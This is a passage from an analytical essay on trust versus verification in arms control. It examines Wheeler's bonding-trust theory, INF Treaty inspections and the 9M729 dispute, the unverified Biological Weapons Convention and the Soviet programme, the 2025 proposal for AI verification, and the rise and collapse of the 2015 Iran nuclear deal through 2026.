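Nicholas Wheeler built a general theory on this case in his 2018 book *Trusting Enemies*. He argues that leaders can start by calculating the risk of betrayal, but may form a bond if they meet in person and each is open to the idea that the other's country is arming out of fear. In the strongest form of this "bonding trust", they stop calculating the risk and can then read each other's peaceful signals correctly. Conciliatory gestures between enemies often fail because the recipient explains them away, so a theory of how some succeed would be useful.

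The reviewers in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) admire Wheeler's work but find the conditions very demanding. Of Wheeler's three main cases, only the American-Soviet one produced both a bond and a lasting agreement. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other at Lahore, but Pakistan's military leaders sabotaged the result. In the third case, Barack Obama and Iran's Supreme Leader never met.

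Janice Gross Stein, one of the reviewers, adds two cases in which trust and agreement did not go together. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely, yet their countries made a peace that has lasted. Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un spoke warmly of each other, but their second summit, in Hanoi in 2019, ended without a deal. Wheeler replies that Begin did not read Sadat's visit to Jerusalem as a sign of peaceful intent, and that a treaty required American mediation. He seems to concede that enemies can reach a durable agreement without trusting each other. On Trump and Kim, he says the evidence is too thin to tell a real bond from what he and Marcus Holmes call "fake bonding", in which a leader feigns friendship to extract concessions.

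Fake bonding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on interpersonal trust. A leader has to judge at the time whether the other's warmth is real, without the private papers that historians can check decades later. Another reviewer, Keren Yarhi-Milo, points out that the theory also does not explain how trust passes from two leaders to the officials and soldiers who must carry out an agreement.

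### Changed Soviet interests, and what inspection added

Gorbachev may have needed the treaty whatever he thought of Reagan, because the Soviet economy was weak and the arms race was expensive. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped him win support at home, but they note that his main rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have been more confrontational under the same pressure. This is a fair reply to the claim that *any* Soviet leader would have signed. It shows that Gorbachev mattered, but not how much his trust in Reagan contributed.

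American officials have tended to credit strength for the treaty. The historian Stephan Kieninger describes Shultz's view that NATO had to deploy its own missiles in 1983 before Moscow would give up the SS-20. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev and two of his senior advisers denied that American military power had intimidated them, although they were unlikely to admit it if it had. In her book on arms control agreements, which New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises, Jane Vaynman argues more generally that a change of leadership can make such agreements possible by creating uncertainty about an adversary.

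The Soviet political leadership also changed its view of inspection. By 1986 it had begun to suspect that the generals were protecting their own reputations. Akhromeyev warned the Politburo that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. His civilian colleagues decided that this would embarrass the army without much affecting the balance of power, and inspections could also give Gorbachev a better view of his own military. These reasons for accepting inspection did not depend on trusting Reagan. Most likely, Soviet interests and judgements changed first, and Gorbachev's growing confidence in Reagan then made him willing to go further and faster in 1987.

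Inspection may have built some trust, but mostly in the procedures. The Federation of American Scientists history describes a professionalism that developed among inspectors and escorts over hundreds of visits. This professionalism did not depend on the leaders who had signed the treaty. Reagan left office less than eight months after the treaty came into force, so most of the destruction happened under his successor. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) reports that six of the new states had sites open to inspection when the Soviet Union broke up. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine divided the inspections of American sites among themselves, and the system continued. Interpersonal trust may have played a part in the signing, but it cannot explain why the system continued after the breakup.

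### The trade-off between transparency and security

Most rivals never reach such an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why with a model in which one state may arm and another may monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, as in the inspection game, but not so much that the monitoring state does better by using the information than by keeping the agreement. Inspectors who can detect a banned weapon may also learn where the other weapons are, how well they work and how to attack them.

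In simplified form, the upper limit comes from the condition

W(t) + R ≤ D

where t is the level of monitoring, from 0 for none to 1 for complete access. D is the total value of the agreement to both states. W(t) is what the monitoring state could get by exploiting what it has learned, and R is what the other state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. Suppose that D is 100, R is 45 and W is 40 without inspections. If complete access raises W by 10, the left side reaches 95 and any level of monitoring is safe. If complete access raises W by 50, the condition becomes 40 + 50t + 45 ≤ 100, so t can be no higher than 0.3. An agreement that needs monitoring of at least 0.5 to deter cheating is then impossible, even though both states would gain from it.

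In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military use, however tempting cheating may be. They say that sufficient monitoring would then remove the need for trust. This is the purest form of the argument for rules, and in their account it so often fails because inspections usually do reveal something of military use.

In the first round of the INF negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, suspecting that the Americans wanted to learn the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and advanced radar. Some of them called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's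 cereal factory. In the second round, the negotiators limited continuous monitoring to one plant on each side and designed the scanner at Votkinsk, the Soviet plant, to reveal as little as possible. They knew that these rules would miss some violations, but both governments now thought the inspections safe enough to accept.

In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the trade-off was much harsher. The office that had concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons in. Complete inspections would have revealed how he protected himself to the US government, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and Washington took this as evidence of weapons that turned out not to exist. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem,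 but only if both states trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret.

Coe and Vaynman's account and Wheeler's are closer than they first appear. For Soviet leaders, the danger of admitting inspectors depended on what they thought the Americans would do with the information. Chernyaev said that one of Gorbachev's motives was a belief that nobody would attack the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman would count this belief as a lower estimate of the risk, while Wheeler would call at least part of it trust. A better scanner can make a government less reliant on such beliefs, but it did not eliminate that reliance in 1987.

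### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The right to inspect lasted 13 years. After May 2001, each side could monitor the other only with its satellites and other intelligence, although the ban itself had no end date.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The State Department repeated the charge in each annual report up to 2018, but officials did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until November 2017. Governments often hesitate to publish such details because doing so can reveal how their intelligence services obtained them.

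Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from fixed test launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and did not restrict ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres. Each test could therefore look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

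Russia denied the accusation. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign military attachés and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. It also argued that the launchers at American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland were banned, because the same type could fire cruise missiles from ships, and said that some American target missiles and armed drones broke the treaty. Washington rejected these claims. The complaint about the launchers had some basis, since the United States used the same type to test a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended. The United States maintained, however, that the European sites lacked the equipment to fire cruise missiles.

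The treaty had a Special Verification Commission in which the parties could raise complaints, but no judge to decide them. The United States also tried to pressure Russia in 2017 by restricting exports to two Russian companies and beginning research, which the treaty permitted, on a missile of its own. Russia kept the 9M729 missile. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and it left the treaty on 2 August. American officials were also concerned about China, which had never joined and had built many missiles in the banned range.

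Longer inspections would probably not have caught the violation that the United States alleged. Americans at Votkinsk could have confirmed that the plant was not making SS-20s, but a different company, in Yekaterinburg, had developed the 9M729. Short-notice visits covered only listed sites, and looking at a closed canister, as the attachés did, doesn't reveal how far the missile inside can fly. The crucial evidence came from watching flight tests with national technical means, which seem to have worked. The alleged testing began around 2008, about six years before the public accusation.

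So enforcement was the weaker part. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains more broadly that Washington tends to act slowly on violations to protect the arms control process. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal fit that description, but acting sooner would not have strengthened the available penalties. Leaving the treaty freed the United States to build its own missiles and Russia to deploy the 9M729 openly.

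The episode also shows a simplification in Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that both sides learn of any detected violation and that an honest state is never falsely accused. In 2019 the decisive evidence was American intelligence that Russia disputed and the public could not examine. NATO governments endorsed the American finding. Anyone without access to the intelligence had to decide whether to trust the agencies that produced it, which had wrongly judged before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

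Inspections of long-range nuclear forces continued under New START, a separate US–Russian treaty. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. New START expired in February 2026. No treaty now gives either country the right to inspect the other's nuclear forces, and New START's ban on interfering with the satellites that monitor them has also lapsed.

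## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspections, whereas the INF Treaty had them for 13 years. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, ratified it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. People often cite this as proof that a rule without checks is worthless.

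### What the convention bans and what it offers instead of inspection

Members of the convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, or build weapons to deliver them. They had nine months from the convention's entry into force to destroy any stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Research on vaccines and other defences remains legal, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, although the early steps look much the same.

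The negotiators left out inspection because they did not think it could work, as James Leonard, who negotiated the convention for the United States, told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in July 2001. The United States also had little to lose from an unverified ban, because Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the country kept its nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

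A member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V, or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. No member used Article VI until 2022, when Russia made accusations about laboratories in Ukraine and the Council declined to investigate. Since the 1980s, members have also exchanged yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes and most secure laboratories. Many governments don't submit them, and *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) calls the results "patchy and variable".

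### The Soviet programme

The Federation of American Scientists puts the Soviet programme's peak workforce at 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, while other estimates go as high as 65,000. A directorate of the General Staff ran the military part. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes. Soviet scientists altered some agents to resist antibiotics, and the Federation reports a stockpile of at least 20 tons of dry smallpox.

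Some of the more alarming claims about the Soviet program have not held up. Older accounts describe missile warheads full of biological bomblets, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found in their 2012 history that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system for its SS-18 missile. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that they also could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons or whom it meant to use them on.

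In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 64 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States did not believe them, but it had no right to inspect the site.

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow. Internal documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the concealment and rebuffed the protests. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was therefore hiding a biological weapons programme in the same years that it let American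 inspectors live outside a missile plant. An American president who judged Gorbachev sincere about missiles could not safely infer that he was sincere about biological weapons.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and ordered an end to offensive research that April. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that his order was "not obeyed". A second senior defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, arrived in the United States that autumn and described the programme in more detail.

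### The visits of the early 1990s

Before Yeltsin's admission, each side had already visited the other's sites to check for a weapons programme. American and British experts went to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Pasechnik had told them what to look for, and they saw test chambers and production equipment that made little sense for defensive research, but their hosts insisted that it was all defensive. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. Alibek, who was on the team, later wrote that he saw no sign of an American weapons programme, but that Moscow claimed evidence of one in its official report.

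In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on more visits, first to civilian sites and then to military ones. Teams visited civilian sites in all three countries, but the governments never settled the terms for military sites, and the talks lapsed. Leonard said in 2001 that the process "didn't work" and that very few people were satisfied with Russian assurances that the programme was over.

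The visitors in 1991 had good access to the buildings but could not settle the argument, because they were trying to establish the equipment's purpose. At Votkinsk, inspectors could use a scanner to distinguish a banned missile from a legal one without judging Soviet intentions.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members began to negotiate a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of 218 pages with four main elements:

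1. Each member would declare its most relevant sites every year, including biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some production plants.
2. Inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared sites.
3. They could make further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration.
4. A member could request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak, subject to a vote by the others.

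More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments at the talks accepted the text as a basis for agreement. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001 and said no amendment would help. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that an American review had found 37 serious problems with the text. Most came down to three objections.

**Dual-use facilities.** Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said that thousands or tens of thousands of American sites had equipment relevant to the convention, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). A State Department colleague pointed out that a full list would have to include brewers and yogurt makers. Inspectors would visit only a random sample of the declared sites, themselves a small fraction of the total. Suppose a country has 5,000 relevant sites, declares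 50 and receives ten visits a year. If a secret project were equally likely to be at any of the 5,000, inspectors would have a 10/5,000, or 0.2 per cent, chance of visiting it each year. The government could reduce that chance to zero by putting the project at an undeclared site.

Supporters replied that some sites are far more useful to a weapons programme than others. Pearson and colleagues cite national surveys suggesting that Canada would declare 30 to 50 sites and Italy about 40. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, adds an argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director at the CIA. A government with a secret programme would like to hide it inside a commercial plant, because the plant gives it an explanation for buying equipment. If it has to declare such plants, it must build somewhere secret instead, which is harder and riskier. On this view, visits make the best hiding places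 unusable even if inspectors never find anything. The argument seems right but limited, since the Soviet Union could evidently manage the extra difficulty and risk.

**Commercial and defence secrets.** Inspectors might learn a drug company's production capacity, and from it the size of its market. Even a single microbial strain can be a trade secret. Mahley also worried that an enemy could combine individually harmless facts. If one declaration said that a site did biodefence work and another listed the agents it handled, an enemy could work out which diseases the United States was preparing for and use others instead. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

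The draft gave the host control over access during visits, and it banned sampling except in investigations. Other governments had reported on 12 trial visits, concluding each time that inspectors could raise confidence in compliance without exposing confidential information. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the effect on American sites "should be manageable". But a host could also use the protections meant for trade secrets to keep inspectors away from a weapon.

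In November 2001 John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued in a speech published by the Acronym Institute that violators would never declare their covert programmes. He said the protocol would give them a "safe harbor" while lulling everyone else into false confidence.

Rosenberg answers that the protocol was meant to raise or settle suspicions so that intelligence agencies would know where to look, and was never supposed to prove compliance. A clean result from such a weak inspection should barely lower a careful reader's suspicion, but Bolton worried about readers who would drop their suspicion altogether. Such readers exist, and an accused government would certainly quote its clean reports to them. Even without the protocol, however, a violator could claim to be in good standing under the convention, as the Soviet Union did for more than 15 years before American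 and British experts visited its institutes.

Bolton's objection is also awkward because the United States had helped weaken the draft. Rosenberg, a committed supporter of the protocol, reports that American negotiators demanded the ban on sampling, the host's control of access and exemptions for many defence sites. Her account of their motives is one-sided, but Mahley accepted in his own statement that the draft contained several American demands.

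The talks might have failed anyway. China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan had significant objections, and some delegations wanted members to give up their separate export controls once the protocol took effect. But at the review conference later that year, only the United States wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Would inspectors have found the Soviet programme?

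Routine visits to declared sites probably would not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet government would have chosen which sites to declare and left the military ones off the list. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, told the House subcommittee that biological weapons sites have no distinctive outward features and that a violator could clean up before inspectors arrived. He noted that intelligence, not inspection, had exposed the Soviet programme.

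Leonard replied that it is hard to clean up perfectly. UN inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War found far more material for growing bacteria than Iraq could explain, and Iraqi officials claimed that somebody had added a zero to the purchase order by mistake. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors had powers that no undefeated government would grant.

An investigation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have had a much better chance. Rosenberg thinks that a formal challenge in 1979 would have forced Moscow to refuse access openly, and that the attention might have slowed the later build-up, though that part is speculation. The state could clean up a laboratory, but evidence of where the victims had been was harder to remove and lasted for more than a decade. When the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated in the early 1990s, they mapped this evidence and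 found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility. The most valuable missing power was therefore probably the right to investigate an outbreak promptly, rather than the random visits that took up so much of the argument in 2001.

Leonard also expected defectors to deter cheating, but the Soviet record is discouraging. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, yet the first major defection came 14 years after the convention entered into force.

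### What the ban achieved without inspectors

It is hard to say how many states the convention has restrained. The United States had given up its biological weapons before signing, so its compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's influence. In June 2001, when the convention had 143 members, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that 13 countries were seeking biological weapons. Most members presumably never wanted them. Even so, Mahley, while arguing against the protocol, called the convention a "useful barrier" against the idea that biological weapons were an acceptable route to security.

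The Soviet case offers some evidence that the ban mattered. Moscow spent heavily to hide the programme, which it would not have needed to do if biological weapons had been legal. The ban also gave Britain and the United States grounds to protest, and gave Yeltsin an existing obligation to return to. But these effects came late, and none of them protected anyone while the programme was growing.

The lack of inspections also hurt states that were, or claimed to be, innocent. In November 2001 the United States accused Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria of running secret biological weapons programmes. Iraq, Iran and Libya angrily rejected the charge (Rissanen 2001, *Acrimonious Opening for BWC Review Conference*), but the convention offered no way to settle the dispute. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no active programme in Iraq. The United States was under suspicion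 too. In September 2001 the press revealed that it had secretly built a model of a biological bomb and a plant able to produce biological agents, and had planned to make a new strain of anthrax (Brugger, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). The government called the work defensive, but outsiders could not verify this.

An unverified ban therefore has some value. It can guide governments that have little wish to break it, and it gives everyone a standard for judging those that break it. But it gives almost no assurance against a government determined to cheat. The United States could accept that in 1972 because Soviet cheating would not have neutralised its nuclear deterrent. Relying on an unverified promise would be much riskier for a technology that might decide a war, as some military uses of AI might.

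### The 2025 proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) finds little substance in the less than two minutes he spent on the subject. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urges members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening.

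Reliable information about what followed is scarce. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in an opinion newsletter, reports that the State Department has since described specific uses for the system at meetings in Geneva. The essay's own hypothetical example is software that would scan published DNA sequences for signs of engineering and track orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment. The White House has heavily cut its biosecurity staff, which numbered about 30 under President Joe Biden, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

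Software could watch many more sites than inspectors could visit, which would help with the problem of numbers that Mahley raised. But it would raise many false alarms, because violations are rare. Suppose it monitors 10,000 sites, ten of which do illegal work, and flags 90 per cent of the illegal sites and only 1 per cent of the legal ones. It would flag nine illegal sites and about 100 legal ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Somebody would then have to visit the flagged sites, which the convention gives nobody the right to do. An accused government would also want to know who trained the software and who could see its data. If the answer to both were the United States, other members would be relying on American intelligence much as they had in 2001.

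## The Iran nuclear deal: an inspected agreement that collapsed

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. That morning President Barack Obama said that "this deal is not built on trust; it is built on verification" (White House, *Statement by the President on Iran*, 2015). He added that "you don't make deals like this with your friends", and cited the arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. The United States left the deal less than three years later, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with it.

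### The limits and breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. The same centrifuges can produce both, so the negotiators limited how Iran could use them. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the text of the agreement, contains the main limits. The end dates below count from 16 January 2016, when Iran had completed its first steps and sanctions relief began.

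| Limit or check | Length | End date |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of Iran's oldest type, at the Natanz plant | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| A stock of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | 15 years | January 2031 |
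| Monitoring of centrifuge rotors | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. A rough estimate divides the enrichment work remaining by the work the centrifuges can do in a year.

Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of work, and one of Iran's oldest centrifuges does about one unit a year. The 5,060 centrifuges the deal permitted would therefore need about a year. The roughly 19,000 that Iran had installed before the deal would need a little over three months. The Obama administration estimated that the deal would lengthen this breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

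The other limits kept Iran from starting with a large stock of partly enriched uranium. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none of those 7 are lost, enriching the uranium to 3.67 per cent uranium-235 leaves 191 atoms, enriching it to 60 per cent leaves 12, and enriching it to 90 per cent leaves 8. Most of the unwanted atoms are therefore gone by the time the uranium is fit for a power station, and nearly all are gone at 60 per cent. With a large stock of reactor-grade uranium, three-fifths of the work would already be done, and the permitted centrifuges could finish a bomb's worth in under five months. But the 300 kg of gas at 3.67 per cent that the deal allowed contains only about 7 kg of uranium-235, and the usual yardstick for a bomb is 25 kg.

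A year of breakout time was meant to give other governments long enough to notice a violation and respond with sanctions or force.

### How inspectors checked

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked Iran's compliance. Iran agreed to a long-term IAEA presence and 130 to 150 designated inspectors, who could visit Natanz daily on request. Between visits, instruments measured the enrichment level and electronic seals signaled whether anyone had opened them. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under continuous monitoring.

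The agency also monitored uranium ore concentrate until it reached the conversion plant, and kept an inventory of the rotor tubes that spin inside centrifuges. To supply a secret enrichment plant unnoticed, Iran would have had to hide a mine, a conversion plant and a centrifuge workshop as well. This method would not work for biological weapons, because a few cells of a microbe can grow into a large stock.

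A suspicious site that Iran had not declared came under a timed procedure:

1. The agency explained its concern and asked Iran for clarification.
2. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it requested access in writing. Iran could propose another way to settle the matter, and the two had 14 days to agree.
3. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the eight parties had up to 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes.
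4. Iran then had 3 days to carry it out.

The United States, the three European governments and the European Union had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a request. The process allowed 24 days in total, counted from the request for access, but the questions that came before the request had no deadline.

Critics thought 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. In *Congressman Turner's Statement on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), the Republican Michael Turner also said that IAEA officials had told him they would remain unable to verify all locations. How much the delay mattered depended on what Iran was hiding. Uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, so inspectors would probably still have detected an enrichment hall. But the deal also banned computer models of nuclear explosions, and someone can remove a hard drive containing those models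 from a building in a minute.

### Stronger penalties for one side

The negotiators designed an unusually strong penalty for Iran, known as snapback. A government that accused Iran of a serious violation first had to spend about 35 days on consultations. It could then notify the UN Security Council, which would vote on whether to keep UN sanctions lifted. The old sanctions would return unless the Council passed that resolution within 30 days. A veto normally protects the accused, as it could under the Biological Weapons Convention, but under snapback the accuser could use its own veto to bring the sanctions back, and Russia could not veto their return.

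Iran had much less protection. The United States promised to "make best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal, and its administration promised not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted. If the United States reimposed them anyway, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission and then stop keeping its own commitments. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so a successor could leave without asking Congress. Ratification might have slowed an exit, but the United States also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had ratified.

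The promised benefits also depended on people who were not parties to the deal. A European bank could legally do business with Iran after January 2016, but it might still refuse if it expected American sanctions to return. Suppose that each year Iran lost 6 units of value by keeping the limits and would gain 10 from full sanctions relief. Iran would then expect to benefit from complying only if it put the chance of receiving that relief above 60%. Better inspection of Iran would not raise that chance, which depended on American elections and on foreign banks' willingness to take the risk.

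### The American withdrawal

Iran largely complied with the deal at first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it eliminated 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and disabled the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium for weapons. In 2016 it twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, which is used in reactors, and then reduced its stock. The Trump administration itself certified Iran's compliance during its first months in office, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

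President Donald Trump announced the US withdrawal on 8 May 2018. The next day, IAEA director general Yukiya Amano confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments and called the agency's inspections "the world's most robust nuclear verification regime" (Amano (2018), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*).

Trump objected mainly to matters that Amano's inspectors had no power to settle. He complained that the limits would expire, and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He also said that documents Israel had recently taken from an archive in Tehran proved Iran had lied about wanting a bomb. He did complain that the agency lacked an unqualified right to enter military sites, but his case for leaving the deal did not depend on showing that Iran had exceeded a limit.

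The critics' best argument was that the deal's limits expired. Iran could comply with every limit, collect the sanctions relief and wait for the limits to end. After the tenth year, it could build up to 200 complete centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, which enrich uranium much faster than the old ones. By the early 2030s, it could legally have had a large enrichment industry and a breakout time of weeks. A clean inspection report in 2018 was no evidence against this plan, because the plan required Iran to comply until the limits expired.

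Defenders replied that the ban on an Iranian bomb never expired, since it came from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that ordinary inspections under that treaty would continue. Obama also argued that a later president would have the same options he had, including force, and better information about the Iranian programme. This was a strong argument for accepting temporary limits if the alternative was no limits, but it was weaker against critics who believed that more pressure would have produced permanent limits.

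Obama had acknowledged on the first day that the deal would not resolve disputes over terrorism or Iran's allies in the region. He kept American sanctions over those issues and over missiles, and argued that an Iran with nuclear weapons would make every other dispute more dangerous. Putting the nuclear threat first seems reasonable, but it meant that a president who cared more about the other disputes could accept every figure in the agency's reports and still find the deal worthless.

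The critics also had a point about Iran's past. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons before the end of 2003. Iran denied this, and the agency's board then closed the file. Inspectors later found signs of nuclear work that Iran had never declared. An agency report of 31 May 2025 connected some of it to Iran's activities before 2003 and made a compelling case that Iran had failed to meet its treaty obligations, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. So Iran had been dishonest about its past while keeping to the 2015 limits, and governments had to decide how much the dishonesty should count.

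### Iran's breaches after 2019

The United States restored its sanctions in 2018, and many large European companies left Iran although their governments still supported the deal. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile cap and the 3.67 per cent enrichment ceiling, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. Iran said that the American exit entitled it to reduce its compliance.

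The agency reported these breaches promptly, and Iran announced most of them in advance, so detection was no longer the problem. But in February 2021 Iran ended the inspections that the deal had added, and the agency gradually lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

Radio Farda, citing the agency's figures, reported that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg at 60 per cent, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The total was nearly 50 times the deal's cap, counting only the weight of the uranium itself.

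Defenders of the deal blame Iran's rapid rebuilding on the US withdrawal. The caps on Iran's enriched uranium stock and enrichment level were due to last until 2031. Critics answer that Iran could rebuild so quickly only because the deal had let it keep its engineers and store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. They can also point out that Iran first enriched to 60 per cent while President Joe Biden's administration was negotiating a return to the deal, though this came days after sabotage at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel. The defenders' argument seems stronger, given that Iran observed the caps until July 2019, but nobody can know whether it would have kept to them until 2031.

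Britain, France and Germany had the power to restore the UN sanctions throughout this period. They first used it in August 2025, six years after the breaches began and less than two months before it was due to expire. The sanctions returned in September, over Russian and Chinese objections. By then Iran had been under more damaging American sanctions for years, so the threat of UN sanctions was much weaker.

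### Inspection after the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment site at Isfahan on the day of the first attack, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. In September Iran agreed in Cairo on a process for letting them back in, but it ended that agreement in November after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

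The bombing damaged the plants, but it also cut off the best available information about the uranium. PBS reported that by February 2026 the agency could provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and a ceasefire followed in April.

In June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of nuclear talks. Iran was to dilute its enriched uranium, possibly at its own sites under IAEA supervision. *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War* quotes a senior American official as saying, "We're not in the trusting business." Iran International (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance wanted a final agreement to cover the range of Iran's missiles, which the 2015 deal had left out. Trump, however, suggested that he would accept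 a 15-year suspension of enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. That would have been stricter than the limit he abandoned in 2018, but it too would have expired.

The memorandum soon broke down in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route between Iran and Oman. In November, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. By 1 December, the talks had been deadlocked for months and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

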